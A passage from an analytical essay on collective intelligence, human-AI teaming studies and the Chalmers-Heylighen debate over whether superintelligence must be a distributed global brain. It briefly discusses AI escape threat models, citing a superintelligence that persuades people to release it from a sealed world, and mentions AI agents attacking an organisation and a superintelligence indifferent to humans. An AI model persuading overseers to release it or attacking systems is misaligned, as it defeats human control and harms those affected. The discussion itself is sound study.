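In Woolley and colleagues' first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The tasks included brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip, and at the end each group played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next for 18%. The researchers called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence.

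The 43% is nearly the same finding as the 0.28, though it sounds more impressive. If five tasks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the variation. A correlation of 0.28 gives 42%, and a correlation of zero would still give 20%. The stronger evidence is that a group's *c* predicted how well it played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52, whereas its members' average intelligence hardly did. A second study of 152 groups of two to five people, which ended with an architectural design task, gave similar results.

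Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the cleverest member's (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the emotion-reading test.

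A strong *c* means that groups rank in much the same order from task to task. It doesn't show that groups are more intelligent than their members, though many people take it as proof of that. Even if every group did slightly worse than its best member on every task, *c* could be just as strong. Woolley and colleagues also had 63 people do the design task alone, but they reported how well intelligence predicted those people's scores, not whether the groups produced better designs than people working alone.

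Other psychologists doubted that *c* exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also thought that low effort might have inflated the correlations, because a few groups that don't try, and so do badly at everything, can make unrelated tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support the low-effort explanation.

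The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), favours Woolley's side. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the members' individual skill. But *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from Riedl and Kim's own team, only about half had been published, and most of the studies left out had reached different conclusions.

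Independent evidence is weaker. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined eight samples with 857 groups and found that *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, half of what the checkers games had suggested. Only five of those samples, with fewer than half of the groups, took members' intelligence into account. This matters because Bates and Gupta found that members' IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups, in which case *c* would mostly be ordinary intelligence. Barlow reports research on groups that met online, the setting closest to a global brain, and gives the result in his title, *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*.

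There may also be more than one factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors, roughly acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems, fitted better than one. The result is tentative because there were so few groups. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, a preprint by Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), divides the general factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning. It covers the same number of studies (22), people (5,279) and groups (1,356) as the 2021 analysis, so it seems to examine the same data more closely and cannot count as a second confirmation.

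Some groups probably do better than others across a range of tasks. Researchers still disagree about how much of this comes from the way members interact and how much from who the members are.

### Adding people to an AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested the first two meanings much more directly. They collected 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They called the result augmentation when the combination beat the people alone, and synergy when it also beat the AI alone.

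They found augmentation but, on average, no synergy. To compare different kinds of tests, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The combinations scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the people or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people would gain about 6 points by using an AI, but the pair would score about 2 points less than the better of the two alone.

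The average hides a large difference between cases. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised the score by 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered the score by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments, which used the same design and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
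|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. Suppose people overrule the AI on 20 out of 100 hotel reviews, and are right 8 times and wrong 12 times. They correct 8 mistakes and make 12 new ones, so the score falls from the AI's 73 to 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, so the bird-watchers overruled the AI in the right places, while people who are bad at a task don't know when they are wrong. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

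The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 measurements came from creative tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, both did the whole job and then had to reconcile their answers. Just three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but three experiments are too few to prove a benefit.

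The experiments behind these figures appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used AI systems far weaker than today's, so the averages may have changed considerably since. The underlying pattern will probably last longer, and it is awkward for anyone who expects people to remain useful parts of a global brain. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, adding a person will lower the score on more of them, unless the person does part of the work better or learns when not to intervene. Safety or legal responsibility may still justify keeping a person in charge, even where doing so doesn't improve the answers.

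The meta-analysis does not cover problems that neither people nor AI could solve alone. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments in which people and AI had each attempted the task separately, so a human–AI version of Ben and Carl's question about the king would not have met that requirement.

### When people see one another's guesses

Connections among people can also do harm. Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. The students learned nothing about the others' guesses on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on two, and saw everyone's guesses on the other two.

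The first guesses were often far off. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, but the students' average was 2,644, because a few of them guessed enormous numbers. Over all the questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's guess only 21% of the time. This is consistent with the diversity prediction theorem, since a few huge errors also make the average individual error huge. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large numbers (the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100). The geometric mean for population density was 132, and over all the questions it was closer to the truth than an individual's guess 77% of the time.

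When students could see the others' guesses, their own guesses moved closer together, but the group's answer did not become significantly more accurate. If anything, its error fell slightly. Before the students saw other guesses, the truth tended to lie nearer the middle of the 12 guesses. Afterwards it lay further out, and the range around the middle had to extend, on average, one more guess on each side to include it. The students also became more confident than those who had seen nothing. A minister who consulted 12 such advisers might therefore mistake their closer agreement and greater confidence for a sign that they had learned something.

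Whether influence helps depends on what people would have guessed without it. The model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reproduces the results of an earlier experiment, supports this: the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence is useful. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, give the clearest account of why. They describe a group's answer after discussion as

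group's answer = *ω* × leader's guess + (1 − *ω*) × average of all guesses

where *ω* is the extra weight of the most influential member, who could be anyone. Suppose ten people guess the contents of the 1,000-bean jar. Nine say 900 and one says 11,900, so the plain average is 2,000. If *ω* is one third and one of the nine leads the discussion, the answer improves to about 1,633. It gets much worse, 5,300, if the wild guesser leads, but there is only a one in ten chance of that. But if the guesses already average out to the truth, as in the earlier example with guesses of 800 and 1,200, any leader makes the answer worse.

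Almaatouq and colleagues checked this against four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. Influence tended to help when a few guesses were extremely high and to hurt when the guesses were more evenly spread. The data did not support the common view that groups always do best when everyone has an equal say.

### From twelve people to eight billion

Small experiments are enough to refute the general claim that connection by itself makes a group wiser. The claim fails if 12 connected students can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The experiments also identify mechanisms, such as copying and misplaced trust, that could operate in groups of any size. They cannot show how strong those mechanisms are in a network of billions, or whether their overall effect is helpful or harmful.

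Adding people reduces some errors in a group's average guess but not others. If each person's guess is typically off by 200 and the errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses is typically off by 200/√*n*, which is 20 for a hundred people and about 0.002 for 8.3 billion. But if a single source supplies a third of the answer, as in the example with *ω*, the error stays at about 67 however many people join. A search engine or chatbot that a billion people consult could have that much weight. Shared errors don't shrink either, so if everyone guesses 100 too low, the average is also 100 too low.

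Woolley's results are especially hard to extend to a global brain. Members of a group of five can take turns to speak, but if everyone on Earth spoke in turn for one second, it would take more than 260 years. Researchers also derive *c* by comparing many groups to see whether those that do well on one task also do well on others. There is only one global network, so it has no *c*. Researchers could measure *c* for companies or online communities, but they would learn only about the parts of a global brain.

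The larger a group is, the better its best member is likely to be, and the harder that member is to outperform. If ability at some task follows a bell curve, the best of three people is typically about 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 8.3 billion is more than 6. A network of billions can therefore do far better than its average member and still do worse than its best one. Solving a problem that no member could solve alone, such as eradicating smallpox, is easier, but humanity was solving problems of this kind long before the internet.

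A large network could gain most by finding the right member for each question, which is one of the jobs of Bernstein and colleagues' social operating system. A network that always found whoever knew the answer would beat every individual over a wide range of questions, as the quiz team does when it scores 9, but it would still fail on questions that no member could answer. It would also need a way to recognise the right answer, and the people who judged hotel reviews were often shown the right answer and rejected it.

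## Whether superhuman intelligence has to be distributed

In 2012 Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies. This is a stronger claim than saying that such networks outperform their members today, because it rules out a machine that could one day outperform the whole network by itself. He was replying to David Chalmers, who had argued in 2010 that AI systems would design ever better successors until one was superintelligent, unless something stopped them.

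### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers starts from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers divides the argument into three premises:

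1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI that is more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, shortage of resources or decision to stop gets in the way.

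Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

To get from there to AI+, engineers need what he calls an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Writing better learning algorithms is one such method, but having children isn't, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because making the copy more exact wouldn't make it more intelligent.

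The step to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and that AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence. Since 1.1<sup>49</sup> is about 107, the machines reach that level in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

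Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. He doubts they will stop the process, because even among humans a modest difference in ability can make a huge difference to what someone designs. His example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing as important.

### Heylighen's brain in a vat

Heylighen called his reply *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, after a philosophers' thought experiment about a brain that floats in a tank while a computer feeds it signals. His argument also has three premises:

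1. Intelligence depends on rich interaction with the world through perception and action.
2. A closed AI system lacks this interaction.
3. Only a network of people, computers and other technologies has enough of it for superhuman intelligence.

He concludes that any superhuman intelligence will be a global brain. The argument draws on the embodied view of cognition, according to which thinking grows out of what a body does in its surroundings. A toddler who grabs a hot mug immediately learns that it burns. Without that kind of contact, a mind could spend years refining a false theory of such objects without being corrected.

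The closed system in the argument resembles one that Chalmers had discussed. He suggested first creating AI in virtual worlds, simulated on a computer, where it could not act on ours. But he meant this as a safety measure, and none of his premises requires it. He thought a perfectly sealed world was "impossible, or at least pointless", since researchers can't observe an AI without letting some information out, and a superintelligence could use any contact to persuade people to release it. He also expected an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world to be limited, because the AI could use only the computing power of the machine running the simulation.

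The two therefore disagree less about sealed systems than Heylighen's title suggests. They disagree about what happens once the AI can reach the world.

### Does intelligence need the world?

In some fields, a closed system can become superhuman. In 2017, DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and had it play against itself. Within a day it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, which was already far better than any human player. AlphaZero could learn without the outside world because the rules determined the consequences of every move and who won.

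In medicine, by contrast, thought alone cannot reveal whether a new drug damages the liver if that depends on chemistry nobody has measured. Heylighen's first premise is therefore convincing for knowledge of the physical and social world, but not for chess or large parts of mathematics.

Chalmers's own framework allows for this objection. He separates an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, from the abilities that people care about, such as curing diseases. If programming ability explodes but medical ability does not rise with it, the explosion will be much less important. He calls this a correlation obstacle. A sealed AI could face this obstacle, with each generation programming better than the last but learning nothing new about disease.

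### What Chalmers said in reply

Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a second paper called *The Singularity* (2012). He counted Heylighen among seven wholehearted sceptics, and said that four of them, including Heylighen, had not really engaged with his arguments. If embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, he wrote, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. This would take more work, and in a rough estimate of how long it might take to simulate a brain, he added a century for the body and its surroundings.

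Chalmers was more interested in Heylighen's point about values. An AI that redesigns itself has to decide which changes are improvements. Heylighen said that without values to guide these decisions, any intelligence explosion would slow down and converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason for thinking an AI would lack values was that values need a rich environment, so the problem disappears for an AI that has one.

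That answer is a little too simple, because AlphaZero's designers could define success, winning, in a few lines of code, and nobody can define a good doctor so easily. An AI might have to learn what makes a good doctor from patients, and contact with them alone would not guarantee that it learned the right thing. But this difficulty is about teaching values to an AI, and a network of people and machines also has to decide what makes a good doctor.

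Heylighen was still making this point in March 2026, when his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, carried a post about the "(lack of) goal-directedness in AI". Four months later, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which makes it harder to argue that AI lacks goal-directedness, at least if the term means persistent behaviour.

### An AI with tools, sensors and users

Few of the AI systems that people use in 2026 are closed in Heylighen's sense:

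| System | New information from outside? | Can it act and observe the result? | Does it need people while it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that plays chess against itself | No | Only within the game | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Only what users write | Only through users' replies | Yes |
| Agent that searches the web and runs code | Yes | Yes, on computers | Only to start it |
| AI that runs a robotic laboratory | Yes | Yes, in the laboratory | Perhaps for repairs and supplies |

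Heylighen could answer that most of this contact is too limited. A chatbot can read a thousand complaints that a soup is too salty without tasting it, so it learns only what people chose to write down. A cook tastes the soup, notices its smell, its colour and the diners' faces, and can add water and taste again. But this reply changes his objection to a claim that AI systems have too little contact with the world. Engineers can add more sensors, robots and experiments, so Heylighen would have to show that they can never add enough.

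### Training on what people wrote

Today's language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. That gives Heylighen another argument, because a chatbot's intelligence could be a compressed form of humanity's.

But training an AI system on human data does not make the finished system distributed, because an ability can come from many people and still reside in one person or machine. A woman who learned arithmetic from a teacher and a textbook based on centuries of mathematics can add up a bill alone. Similarly, if everyone stopped writing tomorrow, a chatbot on a working computer could still translate a letter.

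A better reason to include people is that a model continues to depend on them. If nobody updates it, it will lack information about next year's laws or a disease that appears in the spring. If its makers keep collecting new text and asking people to rate its answers, the process that keeps it useful is distributed, even though each translation runs on one company's computers. How much this matters depends on whether machines could gather the same information themselves. They can already measure rainfall without help, but learning why a village distrusts its clinic still requires asking the villagers.

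### Contact with the world does not require people

Heylighen's third premise is the weakest. Even if he is right that superhuman intelligence needs rich contact with the world, a single robot with good sensors could have that contact, as a lone mountaineer does, without being part of a network of people.

A network would not have to include people, either. Chalmers mentions that a large population of fast AI systems might come close to superintelligence even if none of them were much cleverer than a human genius. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. If such a being consisted of many cooperating AIs, its intelligence would be distributed, and everyone outside it would have good reason to be alarmed.

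Heylighen's argument depends on people being indispensable. Billions of people across the planet can taste soup, calm patients and mend pumps, and no fleet of robots today comes close to matching them. But this is a limit of current technology and does not show that superhuman intelligence has to include people.

On the other hand, in 2010 Chalmers counted "technologically extended minds", people whose thinking includes their devices, as a possible form of AI+. He expected them to be only an early stage, because the biological part would limit their speed and perhaps their intelligence. This expectation fits the experiments in which people lowered the scores of AI systems that outperformed them, though those experiments covered only particular tasks.

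A network that still includes people also seems unlikely to get as far as AI++. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in his commentary that intelligence grows without AI, through culture and the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that three centuries of the Flynn effect would add only 90 points. That could produce people more intelligent than anyone alive, but it would not open a gap like the one between a human and a mouse. He thought cultural development was more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to open such a gap within centuries either.

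A teacher in one of his audiences suggested a parody that supports the same conclusion. If a superteacher could train even better teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion". Presumably there won't be one, since the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. A global brain could get round this limit by improving its machines, but the case depends less on the people as more of the improvement comes from the machines.

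Some writers avoid the problem by defining superintelligence more broadly. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk by the Microsoft economist E. Glen Weyl, who holds that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years. In that sense it is distributed, since a civilisation can build an airliner and no individual can. Chalmers could agree about the airliner, but he asks whether AI will go as far beyond people within a few centuries, and the existence of civilisations does not answer that question.

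### How much the world slows things down

A weaker version of Heylighen's objection is more persuasive. Even an AI that can do without people may have to wait for physical processes to finish. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how fast the computer that designed the drug is.

Chalmers gives an example of an explosion with no such delay. Each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first design takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so in principle infinitely many generations fit into four years. (He acknowledges that physics would stop it before then.) If each generation also needs a fixed period of testing in the outside world, the time for *n* generations is

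total time ≈ 4 years + *n* × testing time

once *n* is more than about ten. For the 49 generations that take a machine to 100 times human intelligence:

| Testing per generation | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | About 4 years |
| 6 months | About 28 years |
| 5 years | About 249 years |

Six months of testing makes the explosion seven times slower but keeps it within Chalmers's limit of decades, while five years of testing pushes it past that limit. The need for testing in the real world can therefore turn a sudden explosion into a gradual one, which would give people much more time to react. This applies to a single AI as well as to a network.

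### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. By 2026, AI systems were already doing part of the work of designing AI. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. The company also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI.

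A supporter of Chalmers can point to the 26%, a share that grew very fast, because his argument predicts that AI will help to design its successors. A supporter of Heylighen can point to the supervisors, and to the researchers, customers and writers whose work Claude learns from. On this reading, a company made up of people and machines is improving its own tools, and the lack of a doubling is to be expected if AI research depends on much more than AI.

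Both findings are compatible with either view. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 26 days of the work instantly. The project still takes 74 days, so the pace rises by only 35%. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate 50 days of work. In practice, AI takes time too and people have to check the results, so the gain would be smaller. So the lack of a doubling is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, and the 26% figure is weak evidence that AI can do without people.

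Higher figures would not settle the question either. Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research and still depend on people to run experiments and judge the results. The pace of research could also double because people and AI had learned to work together better, as Heylighen hopes they will.

To separate the two views, researchers would have to take the people away. They could give three groups of AI systems the same starting model and computing power, and let each improve itself for several generations:

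- a sealed group, with no new information from outside
- a machine-only group, with sensors, robots and laboratories but no human colleagues, users or newly written text
- a mixed group, with the same equipment and people as well

The tests would have to involve the outside world, for example by asking for predictions of new chemical experiments, because a computer can check much of mathematics and programming by itself. If the machine-only group kept up with the mixed group generation after generation, Heylighen's third premise would be false. If it levelled off while the mixed group kept improving, he would have strong evidence that people are essential, at least with the robots available at the time. The sealed group would test only the point on which he and Chalmers nearly agree.

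The full experiment would be reckless because the machine-only group would improve itself without supervision. A company could get partial evidence more safely by reducing human help on randomly chosen projects while keeping the supervisors, and recording which kinds of work suffered.

### "Return to Eden"

Heylighen's claim that superhuman intelligence must be distributed also supports his optimism. In *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen (2013) expects the global brain to acquire four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve our problems, be available everywhere at all times, supply any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Humanity would return to the peace and plenty of the Garden of Eden, and people would spend their time developing their abilities and creating knowledge.

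Heylighen had long thought the world needed such a vision. In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002), he complained that utopias had gone out of fashion and that bad news was making people pessimistic and apathetic. That is a good reason to look for hopeful possibilities, but it doesn't make any of them more likely.

HuffPost (2014) published a sympathetic summary of the paper, listing the technologies behind each prediction. AI and online courses would spread knowledge, connected sensors would make the system present everywhere, and robots and 3D printers would make goods cheap. The summary describes benevolence as the "hardest to justify with mechanisms". The case for it is that people tend to become less violent as they grow richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. Even if that trend continues, it concerns how people treat one another and is little evidence of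 what the AI systems in the network would aim at.

Chalmers explains why intelligence may not bring benevolence. He leans towards David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could have any values, though he takes seriously Immanuel Kant's view that full rationality includes morality. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could value scientific progress and be indifferent to human existence, in which case it would probably not leave room for us in the long run.

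A whole can act against the wishes of its parts, as in a bank run or in Schneider's megasystem control problem. So Heylighen could not rule out an indifferent global brain just by replying that people are part of it. "The greatest happiness for the greatest number" also offers little protection to a minority whose misery makes the majority slightly happier.

Heylighen expects problems during the transition, and warns of failures that cascade through a tightly connected world, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through a passive life, and a backlash against rapid change. The loss of abilities is a particular problem for his argument, because if people stop exercising their judgement, they have less to contribute to the network, and a machine that works without them becomes a stronger competitor.

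He proposes a "global immune system" as one precaution. Immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and this one might likewise harm the society it was meant to protect. Somebody would have to decide which beliefs were parasites and, like Wells's editors, could make honest mistakes.

The strongest criticism is that individual AGI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before a flourishing global brain has time to develop. One participant raises it in *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), which discusses a chapter on the benevolent global brain and appears with Heylighen's paper in the book *The End of the Beginning*. The participant calls a benevolent global brain plausible but finds no strong argument that it is especially likely.

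Heylighen could dismiss that danger if superhuman intelligence had to include people, because then no separate AI could reach it first. But he has supported this premise less than his others. Without that premise, a benign global brain is one of several possible futures, and people who want it would have to make sure that nobody builds a dangerous AI first.

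## How the different meanings upset comparisons of routes to the singularity

Asking which will become superhuman first, a global brain or a separate AI, assumes that they are two different things. That is reasonable for Heylighen's network of people and machines, but Goertzel's Web mind would itself be an AI. Comparisons of routes to the singularity often overlook such differences, and the resulting mistakes are easy to miss because the same term is used for different ideas.

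### Vinge's and Bostrom's lists

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, names four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
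4. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Later in the same essay, Vinge grouped networks and close human–computer links as intelligence amplification, which he contrasted with AI. His examples ranged from a chess player working with a program to the internet as a whole. He thought the internet was developing fastest of these and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He suspected that the people who maintained computers could not have coped with the machines' complexity without its help.

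By 2012, Vinge's five routes were AI, intelligence amplification, computer networks plus humanity, "Digital Gaia" and biomedical improvement. Networks were again a separate route. In Digital Gaia, the intelligence would come from huge numbers of small processors and sensors in everyday objects. He had hinted at this in 1993, when he wrote that if networking spread widely enough, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

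The philosopher Nick Bostrom also describes five paths in *Superintelligence* (2014): AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running a copy of it as software), biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The last path is the gradual improvement of the links among people and between people and machines, and he gives it only about three pages. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on these paths, lists language, writing and printing as earlier improvements of this kind.

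Bostrom then turns to the "seemingly more fanciful idea" that the internet might wake up and become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He finds it at least conceivable that a web-based system could have all the computing power it needed but lack one crucial ingredient, and that it would "blaze up with superintelligence" once somebody added that ingredient. If the ingredient were a better learning algorithm, for example, this would be a breakthrough in AI that happened to take place on the internet. Bostrom notes that the scenario merges with the AI path.

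### Where each sense falls on Vinge's list

This section sorts the senses of "global brain" by route. Neither Vinge nor Bostrom did so, and some of the writers it covers might dispute the sorting.

Goertzel's societal mind and the web that learns from its users belong under computer networks plus humanity. So does the human superorganism, at least if it becomes more intelligent through better communication. The Web mind belongs under AI, because people would consult it without being parts of it.

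Turchin's linked nervous systems fit best under intelligence amplification. They would form a network too, but the gain would come from a direct connection to the brain. Vinge counts every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence, so a world encyclopaedia is also a form of amplification, though a much weaker one.

Digital Gaia is a planet of sensors. Otlet's machinery for recording everything in the universe would have been an early version, and Liu and Shi's Internet brain, with cameras for eyes, is a later one. Schneider describes a "world-state sensor program" that would watch for biological weapons, pandemics, environmental hazards and threats to computer networks.

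Schneider's global brain as a whole falls under two routes, AI and networks plus humanity, because it is an artificial system whose nodes include human users.

A planetary consciousness is not a route to the singularity, because the singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence and a planet could have experiences without being more intelligent than a person. The phrase "wake up" makes this easy to forget, since it can mean becoming conscious or starting to work.

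The remaining route, biomedical improvement, seems to have little to do with any global brain, although Schneider mentions implants of trained brain tissue, grown from stem cells, that might help connect people to one. "The global brain" therefore overlaps with at least four of the five routes on the 2012 list, and someone who adds it as a sixth has not said what they are adding.

The five questions separate the senses more finely:

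| Sense | What are the parts? | Where does the intelligence lie? | Who controls it? | Is it conscious? | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human superorganism | People and their machines | In people and their exchanges | Nobody as a whole | Its members are | Disputed |
| World encyclopaedia | Texts, editors and readers | In the editors and readers | The editors | No | Nearly, as Wikipedia |
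| Web that learns | Pages, links and readers | In the links and the readers' choices | Nobody in the plan, companies in practice | No claim | In part |
| Planetary consciousness | People and their communications | In the whole | Unclear | Yes | Nobody has shown it |
| Societal mind | Human society, using the internet | In people's interactions | Humanity as a whole | Some hope so | In part |
| Web mind | AI software and the web's contents | In the software | Its engineers and, increasingly, itself | Left open | No |
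| Linked nervous systems | People with connected brains | In the connected brains | Unclear | Its members are, perhaps jointly | No |
| Planet of sensors | Sensors, machines and programs | In the programs that combine the readings | The owners | No claim | In part |
| AI with people as nodes | AI systems, data centres, sensors and users | In the system as a whole | An organisation or the system itself | No claim | Perhaps |

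No two rows are alike. The Web mind and the world encyclopaedia, for example, have almost nothing in common except that both involve a large store of text.

### Will the global brain arrive before AGI?

This sounds like an ordinary forecasting question, but the answer depends mainly on the sense.

A world encyclopaedia has already arrived, if Wikipedia is close enough to what Wells wanted. Much of the web that learns has also arrived, as search engines and recommender systems, and so has much of the planet of sensors. Howard Bloom's mass mind of bacteria predates any AGI by billions of years. If the human superorganism has to be an individual in the biologists' strict sense, it has probably not arrived, and building an AGI would do little to bring it closer.

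It makes no sense to say that the Web mind could arrive before AGI, because a Web mind that could think roughly as broadly as a person would itself be an AGI. At most, it could be the first AGI.

Schneider's global brain could come before AGI, after it or without it, because a savant system is enough to meet her definition. Someone could therefore accept her whole argument and still expect that AGI will never exist.

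In *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel gives the opposite order, in which AGI has to come first because it is part of the global brain. He predicts that "early-stage AGI systems" will interact with groups of people and with narrow AIs, and that together they will form the global brain, which will then become superintelligent. He also imagines several powerful AGIs on the internet forming a "mindplex", a collection of minds that can put thoughts directly into one another, merge and separate again.

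In the remaining senses, a global brain and an AGI are separate things, and either could come first. Heylighen and the critic in *Dialogue 11.1*, for example, disagree about whether a superhuman network of people and machines will arrive before a dominant AGI. This is how people usually understand the question. Surgeons might also link nervous systems before anyone builds an AGI, or humanity might awaken in the way Russell hoped. But nobody would know how to tell whether a planetary consciousness had come first.

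Suppose a pollster asks 100 forecasters whether the global brain will arrive before AGI. Forty think of an encyclopaedia and answer yes. Thirty think of the Web mind or of Goertzel's later network and answer no. The other 30 think of Heylighen's network, and half of them answer yes. Only this last group considered human networks, and it was evenly split, but the pollster's overall figure of 55% would suggest mild confidence in them.

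### Counting one route twice

The length of a list affects how likely the singularity seems. Vinge called the existence of several means "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur", and Bostrom likewise writes that the many paths "should increase our confidence that we will eventually get there". The reasoning is sound if the routes really are separate. If each of *n* routes has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

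chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each route independently has a 20% chance of leading to the singularity, the chance that at least one does is 59% with four routes and 67% with five. But adding "the global brain" to Vinge's four routes of 1993 should leave the chance at 59% if the term means the Web mind, because that is a form of AI, which is already on the list. The same is true if it means the internet and its users, which are also on the list.

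Even separate routes can fail together. Vinge points out that his first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Suppose there is a 50% chance that hardware improves enough, and that each of the three then has an independent 40% chance of success. Each has a 20% chance overall. If biology is an independent fourth route, also with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 51%. It would be 59% if all four were independent, but inadequate hardware would block three of them at once.

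Goertzel's later sense of the term makes double counting especially easy. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book with the same main title, that researchers at the Global Brain Institute were exploring the idea that the global brain, "rather than any individual AGI software system", would become superintelligent. The early AGI systems would be parts of the global brain, so a breakthrough in AGI would make both outcomes more likely, even though the quotation contrasts them. A table with separate rows for AGI and the global brain would count the same breakthrough twice.

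Writers can also count two routes as one. Schneider writes of "an older global brain hypothesis" and cites both Heylighen and Goertzel for it. She quotes Goertzel on the birth of "a global Web mind", then says that supporters of the older view expect the internet to link its users into a single system that is something like self-aware. That expectation fits Goertzel's societal mind much better than his Web mind. The difference matters for judging each route's record, because the closure of Webmind may count a little against Goertzel's route, but Heylighen's did not depend on Goertzel's software.

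### Evidence from the wrong global brain

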